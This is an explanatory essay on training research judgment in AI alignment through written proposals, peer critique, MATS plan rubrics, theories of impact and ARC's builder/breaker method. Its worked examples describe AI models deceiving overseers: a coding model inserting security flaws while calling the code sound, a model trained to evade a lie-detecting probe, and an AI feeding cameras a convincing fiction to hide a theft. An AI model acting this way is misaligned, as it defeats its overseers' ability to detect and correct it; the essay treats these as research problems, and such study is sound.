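# Writing research proposals and critiquing others' work as training for research judgment in AI alignment

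## What research taste is and why people try to train it on paper

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines AI alignment as designing AI systems that act on their designers' values or, more broadly, that benefit humanity as a whole. Alignment researchers study both what these systems can do and what they must not do, and many worry most about future systems more capable than people.

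Newcomers to AI alignment often have to write research plans and critique other people's proposals and papers, sometimes before they have finished a project of their own. These exercises are meant to improve their research taste, the ability to judge which problems, ideas and next steps are worth the effort.

Writers use the term "research taste" in slightly different ways. Chris Olah, a machine learning researcher who led interpretability work at OpenAI and then helped to start Anthropic, separates taste from technique in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*. He uses taste to mean choosing the problem and the line of attack, and technique to mean carrying out the work, as when a chemist handles vials and pipettes. LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, has a topic page called *Research Taste* that defines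 it as an intuition that leads to productive questions. *Two rules for good research taste* describes it in terms of heuristics, which a person could at least try to write down. A heuristic can go into a lesson or a checklist, while developing an intuition probably takes a great many examples.

Suppose a new researcher has three months, a mentor and a choice of three projects. The first is a replication, testing whether a published method for detecting deception from a model's internal activity still works on a newer model. The second is a benchmark that tests whether a model behaves worse when it has reason to think nobody is watching. The third is theoretical work on how people could check the work of a system that is better at the task than they are. The replication will almost certainly yield a result, though perhaps one that nobody needs. The benchmark could become widely used, or it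 could go out of date with the next generation of models. The theory would matter most if it worked, but it could easily produce nothing more than notes.

In principle, a researcher choosing between projects could multiply each one's chance of success by the value of success and compare the products, but all of these numbers are guesses. Taste is whatever makes the guesses better than chance. Garg calls each project a bet in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, a survey of the projects offered by four programs for newcomers. Researchers make smaller bets once the work has begun, such as whether to investigate an odd result that turns up in week four.

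Good taste is different from agreement with other researchers, although the two are easy to confuse. *IdeaTaste* (2026) describes a test of whether groups of AI agents can predict which earlier work a research community will build on and which problems it will take up next. The paper uses "taste" only in this descriptive sense, with a warning that closely matching the community's choices does not imply better research. Similarly, a newcomer who learns to predict a mentor's opinions has acquired the mentor's taste, including any flaws in it.

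*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gives a definition closer to the meaning that matters here, judging which experiments are worth running before their results are known. It also cites a risk assessment of AI agents inside four leading AI companies by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, which found no evidence that any of the companies relied on agents to set research agendas. Agents now write much of the code and run many of the experiments, so choosing what to work on is a growing part of the work left to people.

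### Few verdicts, many opinions

The argument for training taste on paper starts from a shortage of feedback. Finding out whether an idea was good requires carrying it out, which often takes months. Olah (2021) points out in *Research Taste Exercises* that researchers therefore get feedback on their taste only a few times a year, while an active researcher may have tens or hundreds of ideas for every one tried. He suggests using proxy feedback, meaning someone's opinion of an idea in place of the result of carrying it out. For instance, a mentor can score a whole list of ideas in one sitting. Olah concedes that such an opinion is generally worth less than a result, but he bets that getting orders of magnitude more feedback will make up for the noise in each piece.

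Training on paper is worthwhile if opinions come quickly enough to make up for being less accurate than the results of finished projects. Suppose the error in an opinion has three times the standard deviation of the error in a project's result, which isn't fully reliable either because a good idea can fail through poor technique. Averaging *n* independent errors divides their standard deviation by the square root of *n*, so nine opinions carry about as much information as one project. Twenty-seven opinions, which might take an afternoon, would then be about as informative as three projects, which take most of a year.

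The calculation only works if the errors are independent, but a single mentor's opinions share the same biases. A mentor who underrates theory will rate every theoretical idea too low, so more of that mentor's ratings will make the newcomer more confident but no more accurate.

A similar worry appears in the replies that Olah collected under his note. Christian Szegedy, another machine learning researcher, wrote that most of his research errors came from listening to criticism by mentors he respected, and that most of his best work began as ideas others had called useless or uninteresting. Sergey Gorbunov told graduate students to ignore established researchers, and admitted that this advice undermines itself. Olah saw much truth in Szegedy's remark but warned of survivorship bias, since we don't hear from people who ignored their mentors and failed. He added that many doctoral students would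 struggle to set their own agenda from the start, while others would thrive.

None of this tests whether the exercises improve research taste. Olah calls his text a rough note and himself hardly an expert, and his evidence is that such exercises seem to have helped him and the occasional person he mentored. The arithmetic about noise is sound, but only measurement can show whether opinions match results closely enough.

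Measuring research taste properly would mean carrying out every idea, even the least promising, and comparing the results with the earlier judgments. Kanke did this with AI agents, which can run small experiments quickly. Six AI models read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed five small experiments at a time and ranked them. Other AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, each within 45 minutes on a single graphics processor, and three AI auditors judged the value of the results. The experiment a model ranked first was the auditors' favorite more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke found no evidence that the rankings beat simply taking the experiment the model had written down first. Because the experiments were very small and AI models both chose and judged them, this is weak evidence of how well people choose. The study does show how much work it takes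 to check anyone's taste, and nobody can run the same design on projects that last three months each.

### Why alignment is a hard place to learn taste

Alignment researchers get even less feedback on their judgment, because some of the field's central claims concern systems that nobody has built. A researcher can test this month whether a monitoring method catches misbehavior in a current model, but can only infer whether it would do so in a far more capable one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is about AI agents as alignment researchers, but its description of the work also fits human researchers. According to the paper, the field has many "fuzzy" tasks, in which a supervisor has trouble telling good work from bad. One example is drawing conclusions about alignment from experiments on a proxy for it. The paper also argues that researchers can't count on repeated attempts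 to expose their mistakes.

This problem is worse for some kinds of work than others. According to *Can we safely automate alignment research*, evaluation is easiest where experiments give feedback or where formal methods apply. Of the three projects above, the replication and the benchmark would both produce experimental results within weeks, at least about current models. The theory might yield a proof that anyone can check, but a correct proof could still rest on assumptions that no future system will satisfy. The newcomer depends most on other people's opinions when judging theory, where those people have had the fewest results to learn from.

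Experts also disagree about what would count as progress. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* gives a quite positive view of how well aligned current models are but expresses serious worry about later ones. It argues that the problem would be at the trivial end of Olah's scale of difficulty if it only required training away misbehavior that is easy to detect. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that basic methods of scalable oversight, in which weaker but trusted models help people supervise stronger ones, have worked better than he expected. By contrast, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes the field as nascent, with little progress so far, and recommends preparing for a long pause in AI development. The interviews behind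 *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) revealed more opposition to the standard views than the interviewer had expected, and more disagreement on important questions than an outsider might infer.

Two competent mentors could therefore give the newcomer's benchmark idea a three and an eight out of ten. One may believe that detectable misbehavior is most of the problem, the other that the dangerous systems will be the ones that recognize a test. It would help the newcomer to know these premises, since an average of the two scores would be useless. Several of the written exercises are meant to make such premises explicit.

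### The exercises

A research proposal, or plan, is a short document that states what a project will study, why, how, and what would count as success. MATS's *Research Plan* (2024), the instructions for one training program, sets the length at roughly two to five pages. In alignment, a proposal often includes a threat model, which explains how AI could cause the serious harm that the project should make less likely. It may also be expected to give a theory of impact, which many programs call a theory of change. This is the chain of steps by which the project's results would reduce that risk. For the benchmark, the steps might be that the test is published, companies use it before they release a model, and one of them delays a release as a result. The step that depends on companies using the test is probably the weakest.

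A newcomer reviewing a published paper writes a critique, which is a reasoned assessment of the work's strengths and faults and how much each one matters. In an exchange of critiques, participants trade drafts or proposals and answer one another's objections. A structured review is a critique that follows a fixed set of questions or headings. A rubric is a list of criteria, with points for each, that a reader uses to score the work. Red-teaming, a term from military and security practice, is narrower than a critique when applied to ideas, because the red-teamer looks only for the strongest reasons why a claim, plan or paper is wrong.

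These exercises improve a person's own research only if there is transfer, meaning that practice at one task improves performance at another. Someone may become very good at critiquing papers and still choose poor projects.

It also matters whether training improves a reviewer's sensitivity, which is how well they tell good ideas from bad ones, or only changes their bias, which is how readily they reject ideas regardless of quality. If ten of twenty proposals are good and ten are bad, a careful reviewer might reject eight of the bad ones and two of the good ones, while a harsh reviewer rejects all twenty. The harsh reviewer stops more bad proposals and may look more rigorous, but shows no sensitivity because they reject every good proposal too.

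### Who does them

Much of this training takes place in safety fellowships, short funded programs where newcomers, called fellows, carry out a research project under an experienced mentor. MATS (2026), a nonprofit that runs one of the best-known programs, offers twelve weeks in Berkeley or London with a stipend of $6,400 a month, housing and a computing budget. It has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021. AI companies also run fellowships. Anthropic's lasts four months, according to Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* (2026). OpenAI's runs from September 2026 to February 2027, and each fellow must produce something substantial, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026).

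Participants range from undergraduates to senior engineers and include recent PhDs and policy officials. MATS accepts about 4 to 7 percent of applicants. Many participants are capable but have never had to choose a research problem in this field. During the early weeks, MATS fellows refine or rethink their project idea and learn what good progress looks like in open-ended research. The program lasts twelve weeks, about the length of one project, so fellows can expect at most one real test of their research taste, and any other feedback they get on it will be people's opinions.

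Some programs already try to measure taste on paper when selecting applicants. MATS includes it in the assessments for its empirical track. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, an unsigned analysis of the summer 2026 selection round, covers 393 applicants who evaluated a hypothetical research direction. In comparisons between an applicant whom mentors put on their ranked lists and one whom they left off, the ranked applicant had the higher taste score about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. A composite score for research, technical and soft skills did about as well, at 62 percent. The two scores were almost uncorrelated, so the taste test did measure something separate.

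It is less clear what the test measured. Mentors' rankings are opinions, and the mentors seem to have seen the test scores before they ranked anyone. The 24 applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI tools averaged 64.2 points, about the same as the top group's 64.4, so a person can evidently write an answer that seems to show taste without doing the judging themselves.

### Four positions

Some people, including Preetum Nakkiran, a machine learning researcher whom Olah quotes, think writing plans trains judgment. Nakkiran recommends writing a few pages on why a question matters and what the answer will probably be before committing more than a month to it. Others think criticizing other people's work trains judgment, because a critic can weigh dozens of ideas in the time it takes to carry out one. Skeptics think only doing research trains it, and they can point to Olah's warning that taste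 needs close acquaintance with the work. The most pessimistic view is that practicing criticism can damage judgment, because it may make people quicker to reject new ideas without making them better at telling good ones from bad.

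## The case for writing proposals and theories of impact

A researcher can think about a project for weeks without noticing that it depends on something they have never checked. Writing it down means explaining each step, which tends to expose the steps they haven't examined. Suppose a newcomer wants to test whether a published method for detecting deception still works on a newer model. In a written proposal, they have to explain who needs the result and what those people would do differently if the method failed, whereas in conversation "we need to know whether these methods hold up" sounds like reason enough. If nobody would do anything differently, the newcomer can find that out in an afternoon of writing instead of after three months of work.

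In *Research Taste Exercises*, Nakkiran adds that the few pages he recommends writing before a long project should include some initial evidence for the expected answer, and that the author should then get feedback on them. The expected answer probably matters most for training taste. After a project ends, researchers can easily misremember having expected roughly what happened, and a dated prediction lets them check. Writing might also keep researchers from starting too early. Andy Matuschak, quoted on the same page, says he is tempted to start on an idea as soon as it looks feasible, although he often finds a deeper version if he waits.

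Writing a research plan also takes little time. MATS estimates five to eight hours for its plan, while a fellow who works forty hours a week for twelve weeks has 480 hours in total. Even an eight-hour plan takes one sixtieth of that time, so writing plans saves time overall if more than one in sixty prevents a wasted twelve-week project.

That argument is about how a plan helps the project, though. If writing plans also trains taste, someone who has written one should judge the next idea better, even before writing anything about it. A plan could improve the project without improving the author's judgment.

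### The MATS research plan

For its summer 2024 program, MATS asked each fellow for a one-line project description, an abstract, a threat model and a theory of change. Fellows also had to list the main ways the project could fail, justify choosing this project in particular, outline the experiments and outputs, and sketch what might follow the program. They could leave questions open, and MATS preferred clear, concise writing to exhaustive detail.

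MATS wanted the plan to make fellows evaluate their own projects critically. It also modeled the plan on what it considered an ideal application to the Long-Term Future Fund, so that fellows who wanted to stay for the extension phase could turn it into a real application. The fund makes grants for work meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects.

Graders scored the plan out of 100:

- The threat model was worth 20 points. Graders checked whether the fellow had explained the project's importance, its feasibility and how far others were neglecting the problem.
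- The theory of change was worth 40. A fellow had to explain how the work would affect the threat, state the main assumptions, and consider how the project could fail or help someone do harm.
- The planned activities and outputs were worth another 40. They had to be specific, measurable and achievable in the time available, with a timeline that allowed for failure.

Sixty points therefore depended on the reasons for the project and forty on the work itself. Most of the rubric's questions were about whether the plan explained or included something. Graders also had to consider whether the mechanism of impact seemed reasonable and whether the fellow had enough time and resources. No question compared the project with others the fellow could have chosen, so a clear, complete plan for a second-rate project could score well.

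In the winter of 2023–24, ten MATS alumni graded the plans. The median score was 76 out of 100, and the medians for the three parts were 15 out of 20, 32 out of 40 and 32 out of 40. The summer before, the average was 74, and fellows lost the most points on the threat model and theory of change. They seem to have found it easier to describe their experiments than to explain why those experiments were worth running, which is consistent with the exercise giving them practice at a skill they lacked. These scores don't measure whether high-scoring plans lead to better research.

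The winter fellows also rated their own abilities out of ten at the start and end of the program. Their average ratings rose by 1.35 points for research taste and 1.25 for theory of change. It's unclear how much writing the plan contributed to these gains, because every fellow had to write one and there was no comparison group. Over the same ten weeks, the fellows also worked on their projects, met their mentors and could attend strategy discussions and a workshop on theories of change. Some may have become more confident without becoming better judges, and others may have rated themselves lower at the end because they had discovered how much they didn't know.

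The wording of MATS's question about taste is also a problem, because it gave designing and updating research proposals as an example of the skill. A fellow who had just written a first proposal therefore had a reason to choose a higher number, whether or not their judgment had improved. Ratings for knowledge of the field rose by 1.93 points and for technical skill by 1.53. Theory of change, which the plan gives the most direct practice in, had the smallest gain of the four. The questions differ too much for a strict comparison, but one would expect a different pattern if the plan were causing the improvement.

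Fellows' confidence in writing grant applications changed much more. At the start, 69 percent felt unconfident or very unconfident about submitting one, and by the end 82 percent felt confident or very confident. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted 30 of the 42 who applied. The exercise modeled on a grant application may well have helped, although one of the fund's grantmakers also ran a workshop for the fellows.

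MATS collected its plans halfway through the research phase, which makes them less useful for choosing projects than Nakkiran's pages, which come before the researcher commits to a project. If only 240 of the 480 hours remain, an eight-hour plan has to rescue one project in thirty to save as much time as it takes. That is still a low threshold, but by then many fellows will be reluctant to change course. MATS also told fellows to expect feedback by the end of the summer program, too late to use on the project. Comments on drafts from mentors, research managers and other fellows could arrive much sooner. In summer 2023 some mentors told their fellows to put research ahead of the plan.

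In 2026, MATS still describes a plan submitted midway through the program as traditional, but many fellows don't invent the project they write about. In the largest group of mentors, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects at the start, and fellows then have about a week to try some before submitting their preferences. In a cybersecurity group, the mentors assign the direction and leave the tactics to the fellows, so by the time the plan is due, these fellows are defending someone else's choice. Reconstructing a mentor's reasons may teach them something, but it gives them less practice at choosing than a week of trying projects does.

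### One plan and its rewrite

An invented example shows what a rewrite can change. The newcomer with the replication project wants to test a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether the model is lying. The original researchers trained the probe on lies they instructed a model to tell. The newcomer's first theory of change is one sentence long: deceptive AI could cause a catastrophe, so the field needs reliable ways to detect deception, and this project will help by testing a leading method on a newer model. The rest of the plan is good. It names the model and two datasets and includes a week-by-week timetable.

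That sentence is too general to disagree with, and it would justify any project on deception equally well. A mentor therefore tells the newcomer to describe one situation in which the probe would prevent harm.

The newcomer imagines a company that uses a capable model to write code for the company's own systems. The model has acquired a goal that its developers did not intend, and it inserts security flaws while describing the code as sound. Staff read only a small part of the code. A probe running alongside the model raises an alarm, and staff examine the code before it is used.

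For this to work, the probe has to detect lies that nobody instructed the model to tell, the company has to adopt the probe, and the staff have to act on the alarm in time. The company will probably adopt the probe only if it catches something that existing checks miss.

The original experiment would have tested none of them, because it would have shown only whether the probe detects instructed lies in a newer model. The newcomer now drops one dataset and uses the time to build situations in which the model has a reason to deceive but no instruction to. The rewritten plan also compares the probe with a monitor that reads only the model's text. It adds a control with random weights, because interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even of networks that have learned nothing.

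A grader using the MATS rubric might score the two versions like this:

| Part of the plan | Maximum | First version | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | 20 | 6 | 15 |
| Theory of change | 40 | 12 | 31 |
| Activities and outputs | 40 | 32 | 35 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 81 |

Of the 31 points gained, 28 come from the explanation and 3 from the experiments, even though only the new experiments improved the project. If the newcomer had written the same story about the company and left the experiments alone, the plan would have scored almost as well, but the project would have been as weak as before. So a better score for a rewritten plan is poor evidence of better judgment unless the project has changed too.

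### The theory as a chain of probabilities

A theory of impact with several necessary steps can also be treated as a chain of conditional probabilities. Suppose the newcomer estimates a 0.5 chance that the probe detects uninstructed lies, a 0.4 chance that a company adopts the probe if it does detect them, and a 0.3 chance that staff act on an alarm in time if a company has adopted it. The chance that all three steps succeed is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6 percent.

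Each step's probability is conditional, so the 0.4 is the chance of adoption if the probe works. The rate at which companies adopt research tools in general is probably lower, because many of those tools didn't work.

The best order for testing the steps depends on how long each test takes, as well as how likely each step is to hold. Suppose building the new situations and running the probe takes ten working days, while asking safety staff at a few companies whether they would use such a probe, and how well it would have to perform, takes two. Nobody can test the staff's response to an alarm within the program. Assume also that both tests give clear answers, that the answers don't depend on each other, and that a "no" from either would end the project.

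If the newcomer runs the experiment first, the expected time is 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 11 days, because there is a 50 percent chance that the interviews won't be needed. If the interviews come first, it is 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 6 days. In general, the step to test first is the one with the lowest testing time divided by its chance of failure. That is 2 ÷ 0.6, or about 3.3 days, for adoption and 10 ÷ 0.5, or 20 days, for detection. A newcomer who likes running experiments will usually start with the experiment instead.

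Real answers are less clear-cut, since staff might say no because they can't imagine a probe that works, in which case the experiment should come first after all. The arithmetic works well alongside Boaz Barak's suggestion in *Research Taste Exercises* to find a problem that distills the main obstacle, even if solving it wouldn't sound impressive. For this project, the obstacle might be getting a model to deceive anyone without being instructed to, and the newcomer could spend two days on that before building anything else.

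The 6 percent figure is much less reliable than the order of the tests. If each estimate were 0.2 higher, the product would be 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21, three and a half times as large. In a field this young, hardly anyone can tell a 0.4 chance of adoption from a 0.6 chance.

The result also depends on how many steps the author divides the story into. Two steps at 0.8 each give 0.64, while six give about 0.26. An author who lists every step can end up with a lower number than one who skips most of them, even if their projects are identical. Smaller steps should get higher probabilities, but people don't reliably adjust for this.

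A single chain also leaves out every other way the project could help. Five independent routes with a 6 percent chance each would give about a 27 percent chance that at least one succeeds. If all five need the probe to work, and that has a 50 percent chance, the figure is about 24 percent. Both are roughly four times the original estimate. Whether the project is worthwhile also depends on the harm it might prevent and what else the newcomer could do, so a 6 percent chance of success would be excellent for some harms and very poor for others.

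### A dispute over interpretability

Alignment researchers have argued about theories of impact in public, most visibly over interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a neural network. *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2022) collects 19 arguments for why this work might reduce existential risk from AI. Neel Nanda, then at Anthropic, wrote the list in one to three hours and called the entries scattered and early-stage. He recommended that people rate each argument out of ten to find out what they believe. A small discussion group that tried this gave its highest rating to the argument that interpretability would make other alignment research more productive. The group also rated auditing a fully trained model highly, but it was the most controversial of the popular answers.

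The ratings revealed a disagreement that might not have come up in a general conversation about the value of interpretability. Nanda was hopeful about audits because he thought a model gets no feedback on how it represents its thoughts, so even one whose outputs reveal nothing might be easy to catch by examining its internals. He doubted that the same tools would keep working if they were used during training, because training could teach the model to defeat them. Others thought tools used in training could steer a model away from deception while it was still too unsophisticated to fool them.

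Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, also preferred using the tools in training, and he argued for it in a comment by counting the conditions each use must meet to help. If an audit finds that a model is safe, the model would have been safe without the audit. If it finds that the model is dangerous, the company holds it back and someone else releases a dangerous one. An audit therefore helps only if people were uncertain about the risk, the evidence convinces most of them, and the extra time changes the outcome. Tools used in training need to meet only two conditions: the model would otherwise have become deceptive, and the tools prevent it. Shah added that the probability of each condition also matters.

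A year later he wrote that he had understated the value of audits. If rivals know that a company audits its models deeply, they may worry less about what it will release and be less likely to race it. His original chain may have been right about the route it described, but it omitted this one, and estimating its three steps more carefully wouldn't have revealed the omission.

Charbel-Raphaël (2023) began *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* as a critique of Nanda's list and broadened it as he wrote. He deliberately overstated his claims so that readers would dispute precise points. In a later public debate, *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius Discuss Interpretability*, he opened by claiming that auditing for deception with interpretability is out of reach. He also couldn't see how the interpretability work at DeepMind and OpenAI reduced risk more than other work they could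 be doing. He wanted them to write a plan of what they expected to achieve, which is in effect what MATS asks of newcomers.

In his reply, Richard Ngo objected to theories of impact in general. He thought they were the wrong type of reasoning for novel research, because major discoveries make things possible that nobody could have imagined beforehand, just as nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. In his view, alignment researchers too often reason backward from the outcome they want instead of looking for work that gives useful feedback now. Charbel-Raphaël answered that this argument proves too much, and that the only way to judge a research direction is to argue about its particulars.

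Each has a point. The electricity example relies on hindsight, and plenty of curiosity-driven research has had no comparable result. But a newcomer who must trace every project to an averted catastrophe will either avoid basic research or make up a story for it. Someone proposing basic research could instead trace it to a nearer step, such as a result that named researchers would use in their own work, and say that the rest is unknown. A Google DeepMind alignment researcher did roughly this in a reply to *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. The researcher personally saw the company's interpretability work as a bet on creating new capabilities that other alignment techniques could build on.

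Ngo conceded that too many junior researchers were probably working on interpretability. MATS came to a similar view of its own program. Interpretability made up 44 percent of its fellows' research in the winter of 2023–24, and MATS aimed for 35 percent the following summer.

In a later review of his own post, Charbel-Raphaël wrote that some of its claims were now incorrect but that he was still very happy to have written it. He had become more optimistic mainly because of new techniques, including sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts that are easier to interpret. His critique had still been useful because it committed him to specific claims that later results could contradict. *Against Blanket Arguments Against Interpretability* later credited him with three valid general reasons for doubt, then tried to answer each.

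Looking back at his list, Nanda thought it better to keep many theories in mind than to reason backward from "a specific and fragile theory of change". In 2026, MATS describes his approach to interpretability as pragmatic, meaning that he identifies what the field still needs to achieve by the time of human-level AI, then works on the parts that can be studied in today's models. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticizes this approach. It argues that once interpretability has to compete with simpler methods that ignore a model's internals, only work that improves the measurement survives, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better. The two sides now disagree about which results should count as progress, and writing a plan can at least make a researcher choose between their standards in advance.

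### Worksheets for analyzing risk

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, propose a more structured exercise in which researchers answer a sheet of fifteen questions about their own paper. X-risk is short for existential risk, a risk that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. The first eight questions are about how the work might make future AI systems safer, and the next six are about whether it might also make them more capable. Researchers can use the last question to note uncertainties.

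Some of the questions expose problems that are easy to miss in a free-form theory of impact. Researchers must consider whether a result is fragile, for instance because it rests on strong assumptions or because nobody has demonstrated it on leading models. Hendrycks and Mazeika explain that deep learning has many plausible ideas, so an untested one has relatively low expected value. Researchers must also consider whether the approach depends on human reliability, and whether it reduces performance so much that companies under competitive pressure will refuse to use it. For a devil's advocate question, they must name at least one way the work could speed up AI capabilities or bring the danger closer.

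The invented probe project does reasonably well on competitive pressure, since a small classifier should cost little to run. It does badly on human reliability, because an alarm is useless if tired staff have learned to ignore it. For the devil's advocate question, the newcomer might answer that a developer who trains a model against the probe could end up with one that deceives without setting it off. None of this appeared in the rewritten plan, even though its score rose by 31 points.

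Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for five papers. One introduced a form of adversarial training, in which developers train a network on inputs that an attacker has slightly altered to cause mistakes. In its sheet, Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that an advanced AI system pursuing a flawed objective would behave like an attacker with full knowledge of the flaws, so methods for resisting attackers could help developers build objectives that are harder to exploit. They concede that the paper's mathematical measure of a small change may not carry over to this case. They also list competitive pressure as a problem, because the method made networks less accurate on ordinary inputs and more expensive to train.

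This analysis is fair and reasonably candid, but Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote it after the paper had succeeded. A clever author can connect almost any finished paper to existential risk, and doing so gives little practice in choosing the next project. Asking the same questions before the work begins could change what the researcher does.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also warn against requiring every project to show a direct link to a particular failure, because accidents in complex systems usually have many interacting causes, including weak safety culture, costly safety features and pressure to release a product quickly. Their sheet therefore has a separate question for indirect effects. This is a more serious problem for the probability chain than bad estimates, because some valuable work wouldn't form a chain at all. Allowing indirect effects also makes weak proposals easier to defend, since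 anyone can claim to improve safety culture. A newcomer who relies on an indirect effect could name an observable sign of it, such as later studies of probes starting to include lies that nobody instructed the model to tell.

### Whether plans teach persuasion instead

A skeptic could still say that fellows mainly learn to sound convincing, and there is some support for this view. MATS wrote in its instructions that fellows should understand how to explain the importance of their research "persuasively and tactfully" to funders and others in the field. It also considered the plans when deciding who could stay for the extension phase, which gave fellows a reason to play down their doubts. AI tools make the problem worse because a fluent theory of impact, like a high score on the MATS taste test, no longer shows that the author has thought about it.

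Persuading a reader who knows the subject and is looking for weaknesses requires good judgment. A mentor who has built probes will ask about lies the model wasn't instructed to tell, and the newcomer can only answer by changing the experiment. Better wording is enough to persuade a hurried or less expert reader. What the author learns from writing a plan therefore depends heavily on who reads it and on whether the author can still change the project.

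The format can also reward judgment more directly. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that authors say what would change their minds. A program could require authors to predict the main result and list the changes they made to the project while writing. It could also ask them to write short plans for two projects and choose between them, which would fill the largest gap in the MATS rubric. A persuasive writer can make both projects sound good, but still has to pick one and give reasons that someone can check later.

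None of these changes would show that writing plans improves later research. Many researchers write full grant proposals and receive no money. If they later did better work than people who never applied, the writing might have helped, but applicants also tend to be more ambitious and often already have a promising idea and willing collaborators. Comparing each applicant's research before and after the application removes lasting differences in ability, but the comparison is still biased if researchers tend to apply just when their work is starting to go well.

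A training program could avoid this self-selection by assigning fellows at random. Half would write a plan in the first week, and the other half would spend the same hours on their research. At the end, judges who didn't know who was in which group would rate each fellow's choice of next project. The ratings would still be opinions, and the sample would be small. MATS planned for 120 fellows in the summer of 2026, its largest program so far. With 60 in each group, the comparison would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, which is a large effect for eight hours of writing.

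## The case for trading proposals and objections with peers

The experts who could teach a proposal's author the most have little time to read drafts. But a fellow has far more peers than mentors, and peers can spend an evening on one another's proposals, each defending their own and criticizing someone else's.

The strongest argument for trading proposals and objections with peers is that alignment plans tend to fail in the same few ways. Someone who looks for failures in other people's plans will see these repeatedly, and can then check a new plan for them before anyone spends a month on it.

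### Builders and breakers

Paul Christiano, a theorist who led the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes his way of working in *My research methodology*. He wants to avoid building AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction, which he calls egregious misalignment. His method amounts to a loop:

1. Propose a way of training an AI system that might avoid egregious misalignment.
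2. Tell a concrete, plausible story in which that way of training produces it anyway.
3. Add detail to the story, and see whether it starts to contradict itself or known facts.
4. If the story holds up, revise or replace the training method and return to step 2.

A proposal also fails if it makes the system uncompetitive, because developers would then use something else.

In Christiano's simplest example, an AI system predicts what its cameras would show after each possible plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the system picks the plan with the best rating. This could fail if the system understands the world better than the raters do. It might then find a plan that secretly gathers resources and feeds the cameras a convincing fiction, which looks better than any real outcome. Christiano isn't sure this would happen, but he rejects the proposal because nothing he knows rules out the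 failure.

The third step can save a proposal from a bad objection. In another of Christiano's examples, a system predicts events by simulating atoms and never forms the concepts people use, so nobody can check its view of the world. He then noticed that this was impossible, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of physics that includes the computer itself. A cruder but still alien model would cause the same problem, but a critic who had stopped at the first version would have rejected the proposal for a false reason.

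Rohin Shah asked in a comment how compelling a failure story has to be before Christiano goes back to looking for a new method. Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't, which he called a pretty low bar. That bar suits his search for a method that works whatever neural networks turn out to learn. He gave himself a 25 to 50 percent chance of finding one with no plausible failure story. The same bar is much less suitable for a three-month project, which can be worth doing even if it would help in only half of the plausible futures.

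Christiano himself alternated between making proposals and describing cases in which they fail. ARC later presented this method as an imaginary dialogue between a "builder" and a "breaker". *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* treats it as a cooperative game in which the breaker guards against accepting a bad plan and the builder guards against dismissing a good one. A helpful breaker looks for counterexamples that rule out as many similar plans as possible. If the breaker can find only a fiddly technical objection, that is a good sign for the plan.

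One big advantage of counterexamples over scores for training taste is that a newcomer can check a failure story step by step, even if it comes from someone who joined the program last week. When a mentor gives an idea three out of ten, the newcomer mostly has to take the score on trust. The breaker's biases still matter, but they mainly affect which failure stories come to mind and how plausible they seem.

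### Two rounds over a stolen diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines the problem of cameras that can mislead people. The post announcing it, *ARC's first technical report*, recommends the report as the clearest way to understand ARC's methodology.

Suppose a model called the predictor learns to forecast camera footage of a room with a diamond in it. A thief could take the diamond and put up a screen that shows it still in place. The footage would look normal, but the predictor might represent the theft internally, since its forecasts depend on modeling what happens in the room. A second model, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions in plain language. The aim is to train a reporter whose answers match what the predictor represents about the room.

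In the first round, the builder trains the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence. The breaker describes a reporter that works out what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that belief as its answer. It gets every training question right, so training can't distinguish it from an honest reporter, but after the theft it reports that the diamond is safe. ARC calls this reporter the human simulator.

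The builder next proposes penalizing reporters that rely on late steps in the predictor's computation. The human simulator needs the predicted footage, which comes late, while the honest reporter needs the earlier steps about what is happening in the room. The breaker answers that the predictor may sometimes compute what people will believe before it computes what is true. For instance, it might compute early that the picture will look normal, and only later whether the thief got away with the diamond. In such cases the penalty favors the human simulator.

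The breaker's approach works on other plans too, though neither story is a forecast. The breaker assumes the model learns whatever scores best in training, then looks for a case where this differs from what the builder wanted.

The newcomer's plan to test a lie-detecting probe is a good one to trade with peers. A peer who had just worked through the diamond problem would ask what else the probe could have learned. The researchers knew that every lie in the training data was false, so a probe that detects statements people would call false would do as well in training as one that detects statements the model believes are false. Only the second probe would raise an alarm when the model knowingly describes flawed code as sound and the staff believe it, which is when the company needs the alarm.

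The newcomer can test this easily with common misconceptions, which most people accept but a well-trained model has probably learned are false. If the model repeats a misconception when told to and the probe doesn't flag it, the probe is probably tracking human opinion. The rewritten plan scored well without this test.

### The 2022 contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned the game into a public contest in early 2022. In *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK is "eliciting latent knowledge"), ARC offered at least $5,000 for a training method that handled every counterexample it had already described, even if ARC could break the method with a new one. If several people sent similar ideas, ARC could publish the idea with a counterexample, which later entrants would also have to handle. A major purpose of the contest was to teach ARC's methodology, and ARC encouraged people to ask "dumb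 questions".

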